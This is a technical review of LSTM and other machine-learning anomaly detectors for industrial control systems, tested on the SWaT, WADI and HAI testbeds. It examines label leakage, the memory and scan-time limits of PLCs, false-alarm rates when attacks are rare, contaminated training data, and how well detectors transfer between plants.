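VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

They removed a column as redundant if its variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), was above 10. R² is the share of the column's variation that the other columns can predict, so a factor above 10 means an R² above 0.9. They then trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict the rule-made labels and repeatedly removed the least useful column until ten remained.

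| Stage | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flow FIT101, level LIT101, inlet valve MV101 |
| 2 | Water quality AIT202 and AIT203 |
| 3 | Water quality AIT302, pressure difference across the membranes DPIT301, level LIT301, valve MV302, P3_STATE |

They describe P3_STATE as the state of a pump. SWaT's pumps have three-digit numbers, such as P301, so the column may instead hold the operating state of stage 3.

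They put 70% of the rows in a training part and 30% in a validation part, with the same share of anomalies in each. They then added synthetic anomalies to the training part with SMOTE, a standard oversampling method. SMOTE takes two similar anomalous rows, a and b, and creates a new row between them, where u is a random number from 0 to 1:

new row = a + u × (b − a)

If two rows have levels of 640 mm and 660 mm, a new row halfway between them has a level of 650 mm. If the valve is shut (code 0) in one and open (code 1) in the other, the new row has a valve state of 0.5, which is neither shut nor open.

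SMOTE adds its synthetic rows at the end of the data, so Joshi and colleagues shuffled all the rows. They then divided the data into chunks of 1,000 rows and cut each chunk into overlapping windows of five or ten rows. The network trained on one chunk at a time and carried its weights over to the next, so the whole dataset never had to be in memory. They trained the network on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and ran only the finished network on the controller, though this method would suit a controller that has to train its own model.

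The model is a standard LSTM with 16 units. It uses its final state to calculate the probability that the last row of the window is anomalous, and it raises an alarm if this exceeds 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 0.998 and lowers precision to 0.959, while a threshold of 0.9 gives a recall of 0.891 and a precision of 0.994. Quadrupling the units raised F1 only from 0.982 to 0.984.

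Joshi and colleagues then applied the network to WADI, the water-distribution testbed, without retraining it or choosing new inputs. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts of normal and anomalous rows.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of an alarm that is always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.62 |
| WADI | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.957 | 0.75 |

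They compare their best SWaT score, 0.983, with 0.88 for a convolutional LSTM autoencoder and 0.94 for another LSTM. The higher score isn't evidence of better detection, because those two detectors had to find recorded attacks, a different and harder task.

### Relearning the rules

Three of the four devices in the rules are also inputs to the network, because the random forest selected inputs for their ability to reproduce the labels. The network can check the valve rule from a single row, since MV101 and FIT101 are both inputs. Only P101 is missing, and the network may be able to infer its state from other inputs, such as the level in the stage 3 tank that P101 fills.

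The network therefore largely relearns rules that its designers had already written down. This is an inference from the list of inputs. Running the three rules as a baseline would test it, but Joshi and colleagues report no such baseline. By definition, the rules would have an F1 of exactly 1 on these labels, and they need no training and only a few comparisons a second.

A network could still be more useful than the rules it learned from. It might keep working when P101's state is missing from the data, or ignore a burst of noise that briefly breaks a rule. Testing for such an advantage would require a second set of labels, such as the recorded attacks or an engineer's judgement of each alarm, because under the rule-made labels every disagreement with the rules counts as an error.

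Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, skip the labelling step and check relations between sensors and actuators directly. For each sensor, their method sorts windows of normal data by the combination of actuator states at the start of the window, then groups similar windows. For each group, it stores the usual range (roughly the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile) of 13 features, including the lowest and highest reading and the slope in each third of the window.

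With the example tank's valve open, a frozen level has a slope of zero, which lies outside the stored range for filling. An operator can see which sensor's readings fell outside which expected range. If the method can't reliably match a window to a known situation, it marks the window as ambiguous. It learns its ranges from the recording, so it covers far more relations than three hand-written rules, but it depends on the recording including all the plant's normal states.

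### Shuffled rows and overlapping tests

An LSTM is useful because it processes readings in order. Joshi and colleagues describe shuffling the rows before building the windows. A five-row window could then contain a reading from the first hour, two from the third, and two synthetic rows that correspond to no point in time. The label belongs to the last row, so the other four would give the network almost no information about it.

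Their results fit this reading, with an F1 of 0.983 for windows of five rows, 0.981 for ten and 0.982 for 20. Window length might also matter little because the valve rule uses only one row. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that the network benefits from sequence, and it included no single-row classifier for comparison.

The pump and freeze rules depend on changes in level, which a single row can't show. Three of the network's ten inputs are water-quality readings, which change slowly and can indicate roughly when a row was recorded, so the network may have reproduced those labels through leakage between neighbouring seconds.

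The published confusion matrix raises another problem:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous under the rules | 13,387 | 108 |
| Normal under the rules | 342 | 16,154 |

These counts add up to 29,991 windows, which is exactly the number of 10-row windows in 30,000 rows (30,000 − 10 + 1). Joshi and colleagues list 30,000 rows as their entire SWaT set for training and validation, and a held-out 30% would contain only about 9,000. The matrix they present as the test-set result therefore appears to include the rows the network trained on.

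The windows also leave out the labels of the first nine rows. Comparing the matrix with the listed 16,500 normal and 13,500 anomalous rows shows that four of these nine were normal and five were anomalous. Nine consecutive seconds of a real recording would usually share one label, so the rows behind the matrix were probably shuffled too.

Four hours at one row a second would give 14,400 rows, but the dataset has more normal rows than that, and its classes split into exactly 55% and 45%. The researchers may have resampled the data to a chosen ratio. If so, the 45% doesn't show how often the plant broke the rules.

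WADI is the stronger test because the network wasn't trained on its data. But the rules mark 162,824 of the 271,916 WADI rows (60%) as anomalous, whereas WADI's usual attack labels mark about 6% of the test period. The rules were written for SWaT's raw-water tank and probably don't suit the tanks and pumps of a distribution network, since a working testbed is unlikely to have spent most of its time with frozen sensors and dry valves. Joshi and colleagues don't say which WADI column they used for each SWaT input.

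If most of those labels are wrong, the F1 of 0.957 means that the network closely reproduces the errors. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 58% of the WADI rows, which would give an operator an alarm for 14 hours a day.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they used recordings instead of a live plant, and that real plants have more complex dependencies and varying delays than their rules cover. They do show that a very small network with ten inputs can closely reproduce simple cause-and-effect labels. They also published their code and ran the finished network on industrial hardware, which few SWaT studies do.

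### A small model in a large program

The hardware was a Raspberry PLC from Industrial Shields, an industrial controller built around a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. Running the network used 709 MB of the controller's 4 GB of memory, compared with 701 MB on the laptop.

The model itself takes up almost none of that memory. An LSTM with n inputs and h units has 4h(n + h + 1) weights, so one with ten inputs and 16 units has 1,728, and a single output adds 17. At four bytes each, these weights would take up about 7 KB. The rest of the memory must mostly hold Python, TensorFlow (the machine-learning library that runs the network) and the data.

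The memory figures in the tuning experiments are also unreliable. Joshi and colleagues conclude that longer windows and larger chunks use more memory, but one configuration appears in five of their experiments, with these results:

| Experiment that includes the same configuration | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|
| Window length | 798 |
| Batch size | 921 |
| Chunk size | 987 |
| Number of units | 1,053 |
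| Alarm threshold | 1,098 |

Memory rose each time, although the configuration didn't change. Changing the alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 apparently added almost 300 MB, though a threshold is a single number. Most likely, the experiments ran one after another in the same program, which kept memory from earlier runs. It is also puzzling that the share of system memory in use was 81.6% on the laptop and 81.7% on the controller, although the laptop has four times as much memory.

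Most controllers have far less than 709 MB. Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos (2022), in *ICSML*, compiled the memory of controllers from 16 manufacturers:

| Controller | Memory |
|---|---|
| Allen Bradley Micro810 | 2 KB |
| Siemens S7-1200 | 150 KB |
| Siemens S7-1500 series | 150 KB to 4 MB |
| Schneider Modicon M241 | 64 MB |
| WAGO PFC200 | 512 MB |

Only three of the controllers in their full list have more than 709 MB of memory, and the largest S7-1500 listed has less than a hundredth of that. A 7 KB network would still fit into nearly all of the listed controllers if it could run without Python and TensorFlow. Larger detectors would fit into fewer of them. The three-layer LSTM that Kravchik and Shabtai tested in 2018 took up almost 16 MB, four times the memory of the largest S7-1500, while their four-layer convolutional network needed about half a megabyte.

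Doumanidis and colleagues wrote their framework, ICSML, in structured text so that it can run on ordinary controllers without the manufacturer's help. A structured text program can't request more memory while it runs, so every array needs a fixed size in advance. Functions also normally receive copies of their inputs, which can double the memory a layer's weights occupy, so ICSML passes the location of the data instead.

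Storing weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals cut the memory for one large layer by 75% and its running time by 60%. Pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero so the program can skip them, helped much less on its own. On a WAGO controller, checking each weight for zero took nearly as long as multiplying by it, so skipping every multiplication in a layer reduced the time only from 52 to 51 milliseconds. With 8-bit weights, skipping reduced the time from 36 to 21 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues name both techniques as future work, but the techniques would save little of the 709 MB because the model is a small part of it.

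### An LSTM inside a Siemens S7-1500

Dobrady, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ICS Defense-In-Depth*, trained an LSTM detector on SWaT and ran it on the Siemens S7-1500, a standard industrial controller that also reads the sensors and drives the actuators. They rewrote the model in Siemens's version of structured text and tested nine configurations on virtual and physical controllers, varying the window length and the number of units.

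The small configurations ran on the physical controller and detected anomalies competitively, while the larger ones had clear timing limits. This is better evidence of feasibility than a test on a Raspberry Pi, because the S7-1500 has no general-purpose operating system for running Python. The test also covers execution time, which Joshi and colleagues say they recorded on their controller, although they report only memory figures for its resource use.

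A controller has to run both its own program and the detector before it can update its outputs, so the detector lengthens each scan. Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups* that their Siemens controller, an S7-1516 from the S7-1500 family, stops and halts all its tasks if a scan exceeds its maximum time. Engineers can set this maximum to at most six seconds, and usually set it to a few milliseconds. A detector that takes too long could therefore stop a plant's controller even when there is no attack.

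The cost of an LSTM is easy to estimate. Each reading in the window requires four sets of multiplications, one for each of the three gates and one for the candidate memory. With a window of w readings:

multiplications = w × 4h × (n + h)

Doubling the window doubles the work, and doubling the number of units more than doubles it. In the tests by Zamora-Arranz and colleagues, multiplying two matrices of 180 by 180 numbers took 5.5 seconds with plain code and 1.4 seconds with their optimised code. That is 5.8 million multiplications, or about 0.94 and 0.25 microseconds each. At those speeds, three LSTMs would need roughly these times per window:

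| LSTM | Multiplications | Optimised code | Plain code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, 16 units, 10 readings | 16,640 | 4 ms | 16 ms |
| 51 inputs, 32 units, 50 readings | 531,200 | 130 ms | 500 ms |
| 51 inputs, 64 units, 200 readings | 5,888,000 | 1.5 s | 5.5 s |

These estimates come from matrix multiplication, not measured LSTM times, and leave out the σ and tanh functions. Even so, only the smallest network would fit within a 100-millisecond scan.

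The program can also spread the calculation over several scans. Doumanidis and colleagues ran a convolutional network this way on a small computer acting as a controller. Each scan took 90 milliseconds, and the network needed 13 scans, or 1.17 seconds, to produce a result. The example tank's level would change by about 0.6 mm in that time, so the delay hardly matters in water treatment. It would be a problem for an industrial robot, whose controller may have to react within milliseconds.

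Dobrady and colleagues compared a version that runs in a single scan with one that works step by step. An LSTM suits the second approach because it already processes its window one reading at a time. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total, so if a new reading arrives every second and each window takes 1.5 seconds to process, the detector falls further behind unless it skips some readings. An LSTM that kept its memory between readings, instead of starting each window afresh, would need only one new step per reading. For the largest network in the table, that step would take about 7 milliseconds with the optimised code.

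Training a network on the controller is much slower than running a finished one. Zamora-Arranz and colleagues used an S7-1516 controller to train a network with only three hidden units. Training on 10,000 examples took more than nine minutes even with optimised code, while running the finished network on all of them took a fifth of a second. They limited the scan time by capping the number of training steps per scan. A plant that retrains its detector often would probably train it on another computer and copy the weights to the controller.

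Das, Werth and Morris (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network-LSTM Based Physical Sensor Anomaly Detector*, measured how running a detector on a controller affects the control program. They put a detector combining convolutional and LSTM layers into OpenPLC, an open-source software controller, in a simulated oil terminal with 12 controllers. With the scan time set to 50 milliseconds, the average over 24 hours was 50.04 milliseconds both with and without the detector. The detector took 34 milliseconds on average, and at most 40, to identify and log a false reading. This is fast enough for a 50-millisecond scan, but a controller with a 10-millisecond scan would need a faster detector or would have to split the work.

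### Sharing the controller's fate

A detector inside the controller can read the program's commands and internal variables, which SWaT's historian doesn't record, and it can check every scan instead of one row a second. False values that enter the data between the controller and the historian don't affect it. Doumanidis and colleagues add that an external detector needs its own computer with access to the sensor signals, which costs money and gives attackers another machine to target.

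An attacker who can replace the controller's program may also be able to remove a detector running on the controller or make it report normal operation. If the controller stops or becomes overloaded, the detector stops or slows down too, and the operator may get no alarm when one is most needed. A separate computer can at least detect that data from the controller have stopped arriving.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, lists every model of the S7-1500, the controller used in these experiments, among the targets. It also lists water systems among the sectors most affected. The agencies assess that the attackers are still mainly exploring and developing their tools. They recommend patching the controllers, taking them off the internet, and monitoring the control network with separate intrusion-detection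 tools. Such tools would keep running if an attacker took over a controller.

The detector that Das and colleagues built reduces this dependence by having controllers check each other's readings. The controllers share readings over a network, and each one predicts some of its neighbours' sensor values from its own. When the researchers falsified five pressure readings on a simulated pipeline, the detector in the tank farm's controller identified a false value from the pipeline's controller. This works only where the two controllers' readings are closely related, and the researchers built cross-checks only for sensors with a correlation of at least 0.9.

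In these tests the sensor readings were false but the controllers were intact. Das and colleagues warn that an attacker could still exploit flaws in an unpatched controller to compromise it, that an attack on the clocks could put the shared readings out of sync, and that exhausting a controller's processor or memory could make the detector miss its deadlines. Neighbouring controllers are also often the same model with the same software, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over the others.

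## Using a detector in a working plant

The 2015 SWaT recording includes dozens of attacks that researchers staged over four days. A working plant may go years without an attack, so almost every alarm its staff receive could be false. The plant's equipment also ages, its settings change, and probably nobody has checked every hour of its detector's training data.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

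Suppose a detector flags 70% of attack windows and 0.8% of normal ones. The one-class support vector machine that Inoue and colleagues tested on SWaT had about these rates, judging by its precision and recall. If attacks fill a share p of the time, the detector's precision is:

precision = 0.70 × p / (0.70 × p + 0.008 × (1 − p))

In the SWaT attack period, p is about 0.12:

precision = 0.0840 / (0.0840 + 0.0070) = 0.92

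If attacks fill one hour a year, p is 1/8,760, or 0.000114:

precision = 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.00800) = 0.01

The detector is the same in both cases, but in the second one 99% of the windows it flags are normal. With one window a second, it would flag 2,520 attack windows in the year and about 252,000 normal ones. On a day without attacks:

86,400 × 0.008 ≈ 690 flagged windows

How much this disturbs the staff depends on how the flags are spread. All 690 in a row would make one alarm lasting less than 12 minutes, while the same number scattered evenly would raise an alarm about every two minutes. A waiting time, such as the one in Kravchik and Shabtai's rule, removes scattered flags but delays true alarms.

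A better detector doesn't solve the problem by itself. Inoue and colleagues' LSTM-based network flagged about 0.16% of normal seconds, or about 140 a day. With one hour of attacks a year, its precision would be below 5%. For half of the flagged windows to be real attacks, the detector in the example could flag only about seven normal windows a day.

Koistinen and colleagues cite an earlier paper's view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for an industrial plant. They used normal data to set their own graph network's threshold, aiming for about one false alarm every three hours. They had too little of this data to set a lower rate reliably. They reserved a tenth of the normal recording for choosing the threshold, or roughly 5,000 ten-second windows, but one false alarm in six months is about one in 1.6 million windows.

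Confirming such a low false-alarm rate also takes a long time. If false alarms occur at random, operators would need about 18 months without any to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one every six months. SWaT's 2015 recording of normal operation covers less than six days.

Even a looser false-alarm target can be missed on new data. Shi and colleagues set thresholds on normal data from HAI, the testbed that combines real control equipment with simulation, so that 0.5% of normal readings would exceed them. With one way of scoring GDN's errors, the detector flagged 0.51% of normal readings and 38% of attack readings. With another, which separated attacks from normal operation better, it flagged 72% of attack readings but also 2.19% of normal readings, over four times the target.

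Some detectors may also raise more false alarms on SWaT than they would elsewhere. Koistinen and colleagues found that about 40% of their network's false alarms on the process data came right next to an attack and were related to it. A plant that isn't under attack wouldn't have these false alarms.

Someone has to investigate each alarm, because an automatic response is risky. Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking suspicious network traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack. An alarm is more useful to the investigator if it identifies the right equipment. Koistinen and colleagues' network lists the three devices that contributed most to each alarm. It raised alarms for 20 SWaT attacks, and for 15 of them the list included a device that the attack had altered or directly affected. Alarms can also come late. When an attack falsified the pressure reading on DPIT301,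 the alarm came 14 minutes into the 16-minute attack.

Most detectors monitor only one aspect of the system, such as the timing of network messages, so a plant may need several at once. Running several complicates daily operation, according to *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026). Koistinen and colleagues found more attacks by combining their process and network models, but an operator who responds to alarms from either model also gets the false alarms of both.

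### Attack records in the normal training data

Detectors trained only on normal data depend on that data actually being normal. Someone may export the wrong hours from the historian, misalign the times of an incident or merge files that should have stayed separate. The detector then learns to treat part of an attack as normal operation.

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured how much this matters for eleven detectors on SWaT. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

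- They added attack records at random, labelled as normal.
- They added attack records that resembled normal operation, also labelled as normal.
- They added random noise to some of the normal records.

Contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. With three random seeds, there were 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. Each run used a new threshold, chosen on clean, labelled validation data and kept fixed for a clean test set.

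The table shows the results with clean training data and the largest fall in F1 in any of the twelve contaminated conditions.

| Detector | What its score measures | Clean F1 | Attack records missed (clean) | Largest fall in F1 | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 140 |
| LOF | Density compared with that around its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 37 |
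| ABOD | Angles to nearby training examples | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 250 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 117 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training example | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 264 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 17 |
| PCA | Error in a linear reconstruction | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 1.5 |
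| HBOS | Rarity of each column's value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 4.1 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 6.9 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 4.5 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 6.2 |

With clean data, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 is 0.07 higher than PCA's. It falls to about 0.44 when 1% of randomly chosen attack records are added. PCA's F1 stays at 0.77 or higher in every condition. For the LSTM autoencoder, 1% is just under an hour of attack data in four days of normal operation. Adding more attack data hardly lowered its F1 further, since its largest drop in any condition was also 0.44.

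LOF, KNN and ABOD did even worse, with F1 scores of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.31 when attacks made up 1% of the training records. They compare each reading with the most similar training examples, so a few attack records in the training data can make similar attack readings look normal. PCA relies on how the columns vary together across the whole recording, which 1% of the records changes very little. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.57 at 10%.

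Attack records that resembled normal operation usually harmed detection less when they made up a small share of the data, though LOF, KNN and ABOD still failed as that share grew. The added noise had little effect on any detector. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise strength, so they don't conclude that the detectors can cope with corrupted sensor data in general.

They list several other limits. The study covers one dataset, and none of the contamination was designed to do the greatest possible damage. The validation and test data stayed clean, but the same mistake in a plant could affect all the data. They tried hundreds of configurations for each of the two autoencoders but left most of the other detectors near their default settings. They also split the data by single seconds for ten of the detectors and in contiguous blocks for the LSTM autoencoder.

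The random split could exaggerate the damage. The added records came from the same attacks as the test records, sometimes from neighbouring seconds, so the detectors learned to treat as normal the same attacks they later had to detect. In a plant, the contamination would more likely come from one overlooked incident, and training on it might not stop a detector from finding other kinds of attack. The LSTM autoencoder's result has a similar weakness. Its added seconds also came from the whole attack period, and because they were chosen at random, the windows built from them probably didn't show any attack as it unfolded.

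The researchers reset each threshold using labelled attacks. Few plants have these, so the detectors did better in the test than most plants could expect. The study is therefore better evidence for the ranking than for the exact losses. A plant that can't verify its training data has good reason to try PCA before an LSTM, especially as PCA trains in under two seconds.

Published tests, several of which Ozbek and colleagues review, also show that informed attackers can weaken detectors of this kind.

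### Other plants

Researchers rarely check whether a detector that works on one plant also works on another. The 609 papers that Lamberts and colleagues surveyed used an average of 1.3 datasets each. The datasets most often used alongside SWaT are WADI, a water-distribution testbed, and HAI, which includes a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment unit. In nearly all these tests, researchers retrain the detector for each plant, so the results show whether the method works on another plant, but not whether a trained network does. Joshi and colleagues did apply a trained network to WADI, but they used labels generated by rules, and the accuracy of those labels is doubtful.

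Woo and colleagues compare eleven detectors on all three datasets. The table shows the datasets and five of the detectors. It also includes the F1 score of an alarm that is always on, calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset.

| | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 51 | 123 | 86 |
| Training readings | 495,000 | 784,542 | 896,400 |
| Test readings | 449,920 | 172,800 | 284,400 |
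| Share of test readings under attack | 12.1% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| F1, alarm always on | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| F1, LSTM variational autoencoder | 0.739 | 0.248 | 0.635 |
| F1, USAD | 0.718 | 0.296 | 0.110 |
| F1, GDN | 0.808 | 0.569 | 0.717 |
| F1, FuSAGNet | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.803 |
| F1, Woo and colleagues' method | 0.892 | 0.583 | 0.733 |

All eleven detectors score lower on WADI than on SWaT, and nine also score lower on HAI. USAD, an autoencoder method, scores barely higher on HAI than an alarm that is always on.

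The lower share of attacks in WADI and HAI explains little of the drop in F1. The detector from the first example, with 70% recall and a 0.8% false-alarm rate, would have an F1 of 0.80 on SWaT, 0.76 on WADI and 0.74 on HAI. The LSTM variational autoencoder's F1 fell far more on WADI because its recall dropped from 60% to 14%.

SWaT's long pump shutdown probably accounts for part of the difference. The unbroken run of attack labels that contains it lasts almost ten hours. The attacks in WADI's test period last less than three hours in total, so a detector can't get high recall there by catching one very long attack. Woo and colleagues give another reason for the difference in their own method's results. Their method learns separate normal ranges for each combination of actuator states, and some of WADI's many combinations have too few normal examples to give reliable ranges.

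These comparisons are rough because Woo and colleagues took some scores from earlier papers. They give PCA a score of 0.23 on SWaT, but it scored 0.81 in Ozbek and colleagues' test, so the table isn't a fair measure of simple methods.

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* reports a similar drop. Its own detector falls from 0.832 on SWaT to 0.615 on WADI, the transformer TranAD from 0.825 to 0.602, and PCA from 0.651 to 0.395. The paper notes that WADI has only 15 attacks and that three of them change readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. The precision and recall of the paper's own detector imply that it flagged about 1% of normal time on both datasets, as intended, so its drop comes mostly from missed attacks rather than extra false alarms.

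Both papers report an F1 of 0.81 on SWaT and 0.57 on WADI for GDN, but with very different precision and recall. That is an odd coincidence, so the matching F1 scores aren't quite independent confirmation.

In Shi and colleagues' results, the ranking of detectors depends heavily on the plant. The table lists the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Updated" means the detector's description of normal errors came from recent data instead of the original training data.

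| Detector | SWaT | WADI | WADI, updated | HAI | HAI, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.450 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.835 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.458 | 0.774 | 0.897 | 0.811 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.583 | 0.787 | 0.907 | 0.844 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.886 | 0.823 | 0.838 | 0.825 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.675 | 0.578 | 0.865 | 0.862 |

GeCo is best on SWaT but far behind NSIBF on WADI, while TranAD is worst on SWaT and best on HAI. WADI's normal errors jumped to a new level during the test recording, so GDN and FuSAGNet do worse than guessing there until their description of normal errors is updated. The same update makes every detector slightly worse on HAI, where the old description still fitted. An operator therefore can't simply copy a detector maintenance schedule that worked at another plant.

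Shi and colleagues also used NoBOOM, a collection of chemical-process recordings published in 2025, to test their rule for deciding when to update. Seventeen recordings from short production batches met the rule's criteria for an update, but results improved on only five. They describe this as a small pilot, but it suggests that a rule developed on continuously running plants may not suit batch production.

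Gümüş and colleagues tested five networks on six datasets. Their best F1 scores were 0.509 on SWaT and 0.620 on BATADAL, a simulated water network, but ranged from 0.935 to nearly 1 on the other four datasets. They split three of those four at random and the two water datasets chronologically, so the high scores may be due as much to the way the datasets were split as to the data.

### The same plant in later years

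Even the plant that produced the training data changes over time. When Koistinen and colleagues ran their 2015 network on the attack-free recording from 2017, about 1% of the ten-second windows set off an alarm, ten times the intended rate. That is three or four false alarms an hour, which they consider impractical for a real plant.

Two remedies were tested on the 2019 recordings. The first kept the 2015 network and set a new threshold using the 2017 data, and the second trained a new network on the 2017 data. Both brought false alarms back to the intended rate, but neither network detected the 2019 attacks effectively.

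Koistinen and colleagues suggest that two kinds of change occurred. The first is a shift in the readings while the plant works as before, which ageing equipment, the weather or a recalibrated sensor can cause. A new threshold can often compensate for it. The second is a change in the plant's configuration or the way it is run, which also changes the relations between the readings, so the network needs retraining. They didn't identify which changes had taken place at SWaT.

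The 2019 recordings provide little evidence on missed attacks because they contain only about six attacks each. A separate model trained on network traffic detected two of six attacks in the December 2019 recording, compared with 22 of 36 in 2015. If its true detection rate hadn't changed, it would detect two or fewer of six attacks about 16% of the time.

The false-alarm result is better supported because the 2017 recording covers several days. Koistinen and colleagues recommend tracking the false-alarm rate as an early sign that a detector no longer fits the plant. However, a low rate doesn't show that the detector still works. After a threshold reset, a detector can raise few alarms because the plant is running normally or because the detector can no longer recognise an attack. In a plant that is rarely attacked, the alarm log looks the same in both cases. Staged attacks or simulated faults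 would distinguish the two.

### Evidence from the field

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) write in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* that few industrial intrusion detectors are in use, and that trial deployments have not matched testbed results. They cite earlier studies for this and do not quantify the gap. In their own experiments, they use recorded datasets to look for reasons.

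Supervised detectors need a lot of attack data. Wolsing and colleagues trained a random forest on traffic from a miniature gas pipeline. Its recall fell from 0.987 with all of the roughly 48,000 attack packets in the training data to about 0.44 with 5,000, although its precision barely changed. A few attacks were easy to learn, such as one that used a command never seen in normal operation, for which three examples were enough. For an attack that falsified sensor readings, recall kept rising with every batch of examples added. The researchers conclude that the model mostly recognised the exact attacks it had been trained on, and no plant could safely collect tens of thousands of attack packets.

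Normal-only detectors avoid this problem but have settings that someone must choose. For example, a very simple detector learns each sensor's lowest and highest normal values and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside that range by more than a set margin. Researchers can tune the margin on recorded attacks, but a plant usually has none. Wolsing and colleagues found that some normal-only detectors depend heavily on such tuning, while others work well with almost any settings, even across different plants. For an operator, being able to use a detector without careful tuning may matter more than a small difference in F1.

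The most relevant figures for detectors developed on SWaT still come from the testbed. Koistinen and colleagues' 2015 network would have raised roughly 70 to 100 false alarms a day in 2017. Chen and colleagues' command-checking network needed retraining for one controller after a test on the real plant. Outside researchers can seldom repeat such checks at a utility because, as Lamberts and colleagues note, operators rarely share plant data.
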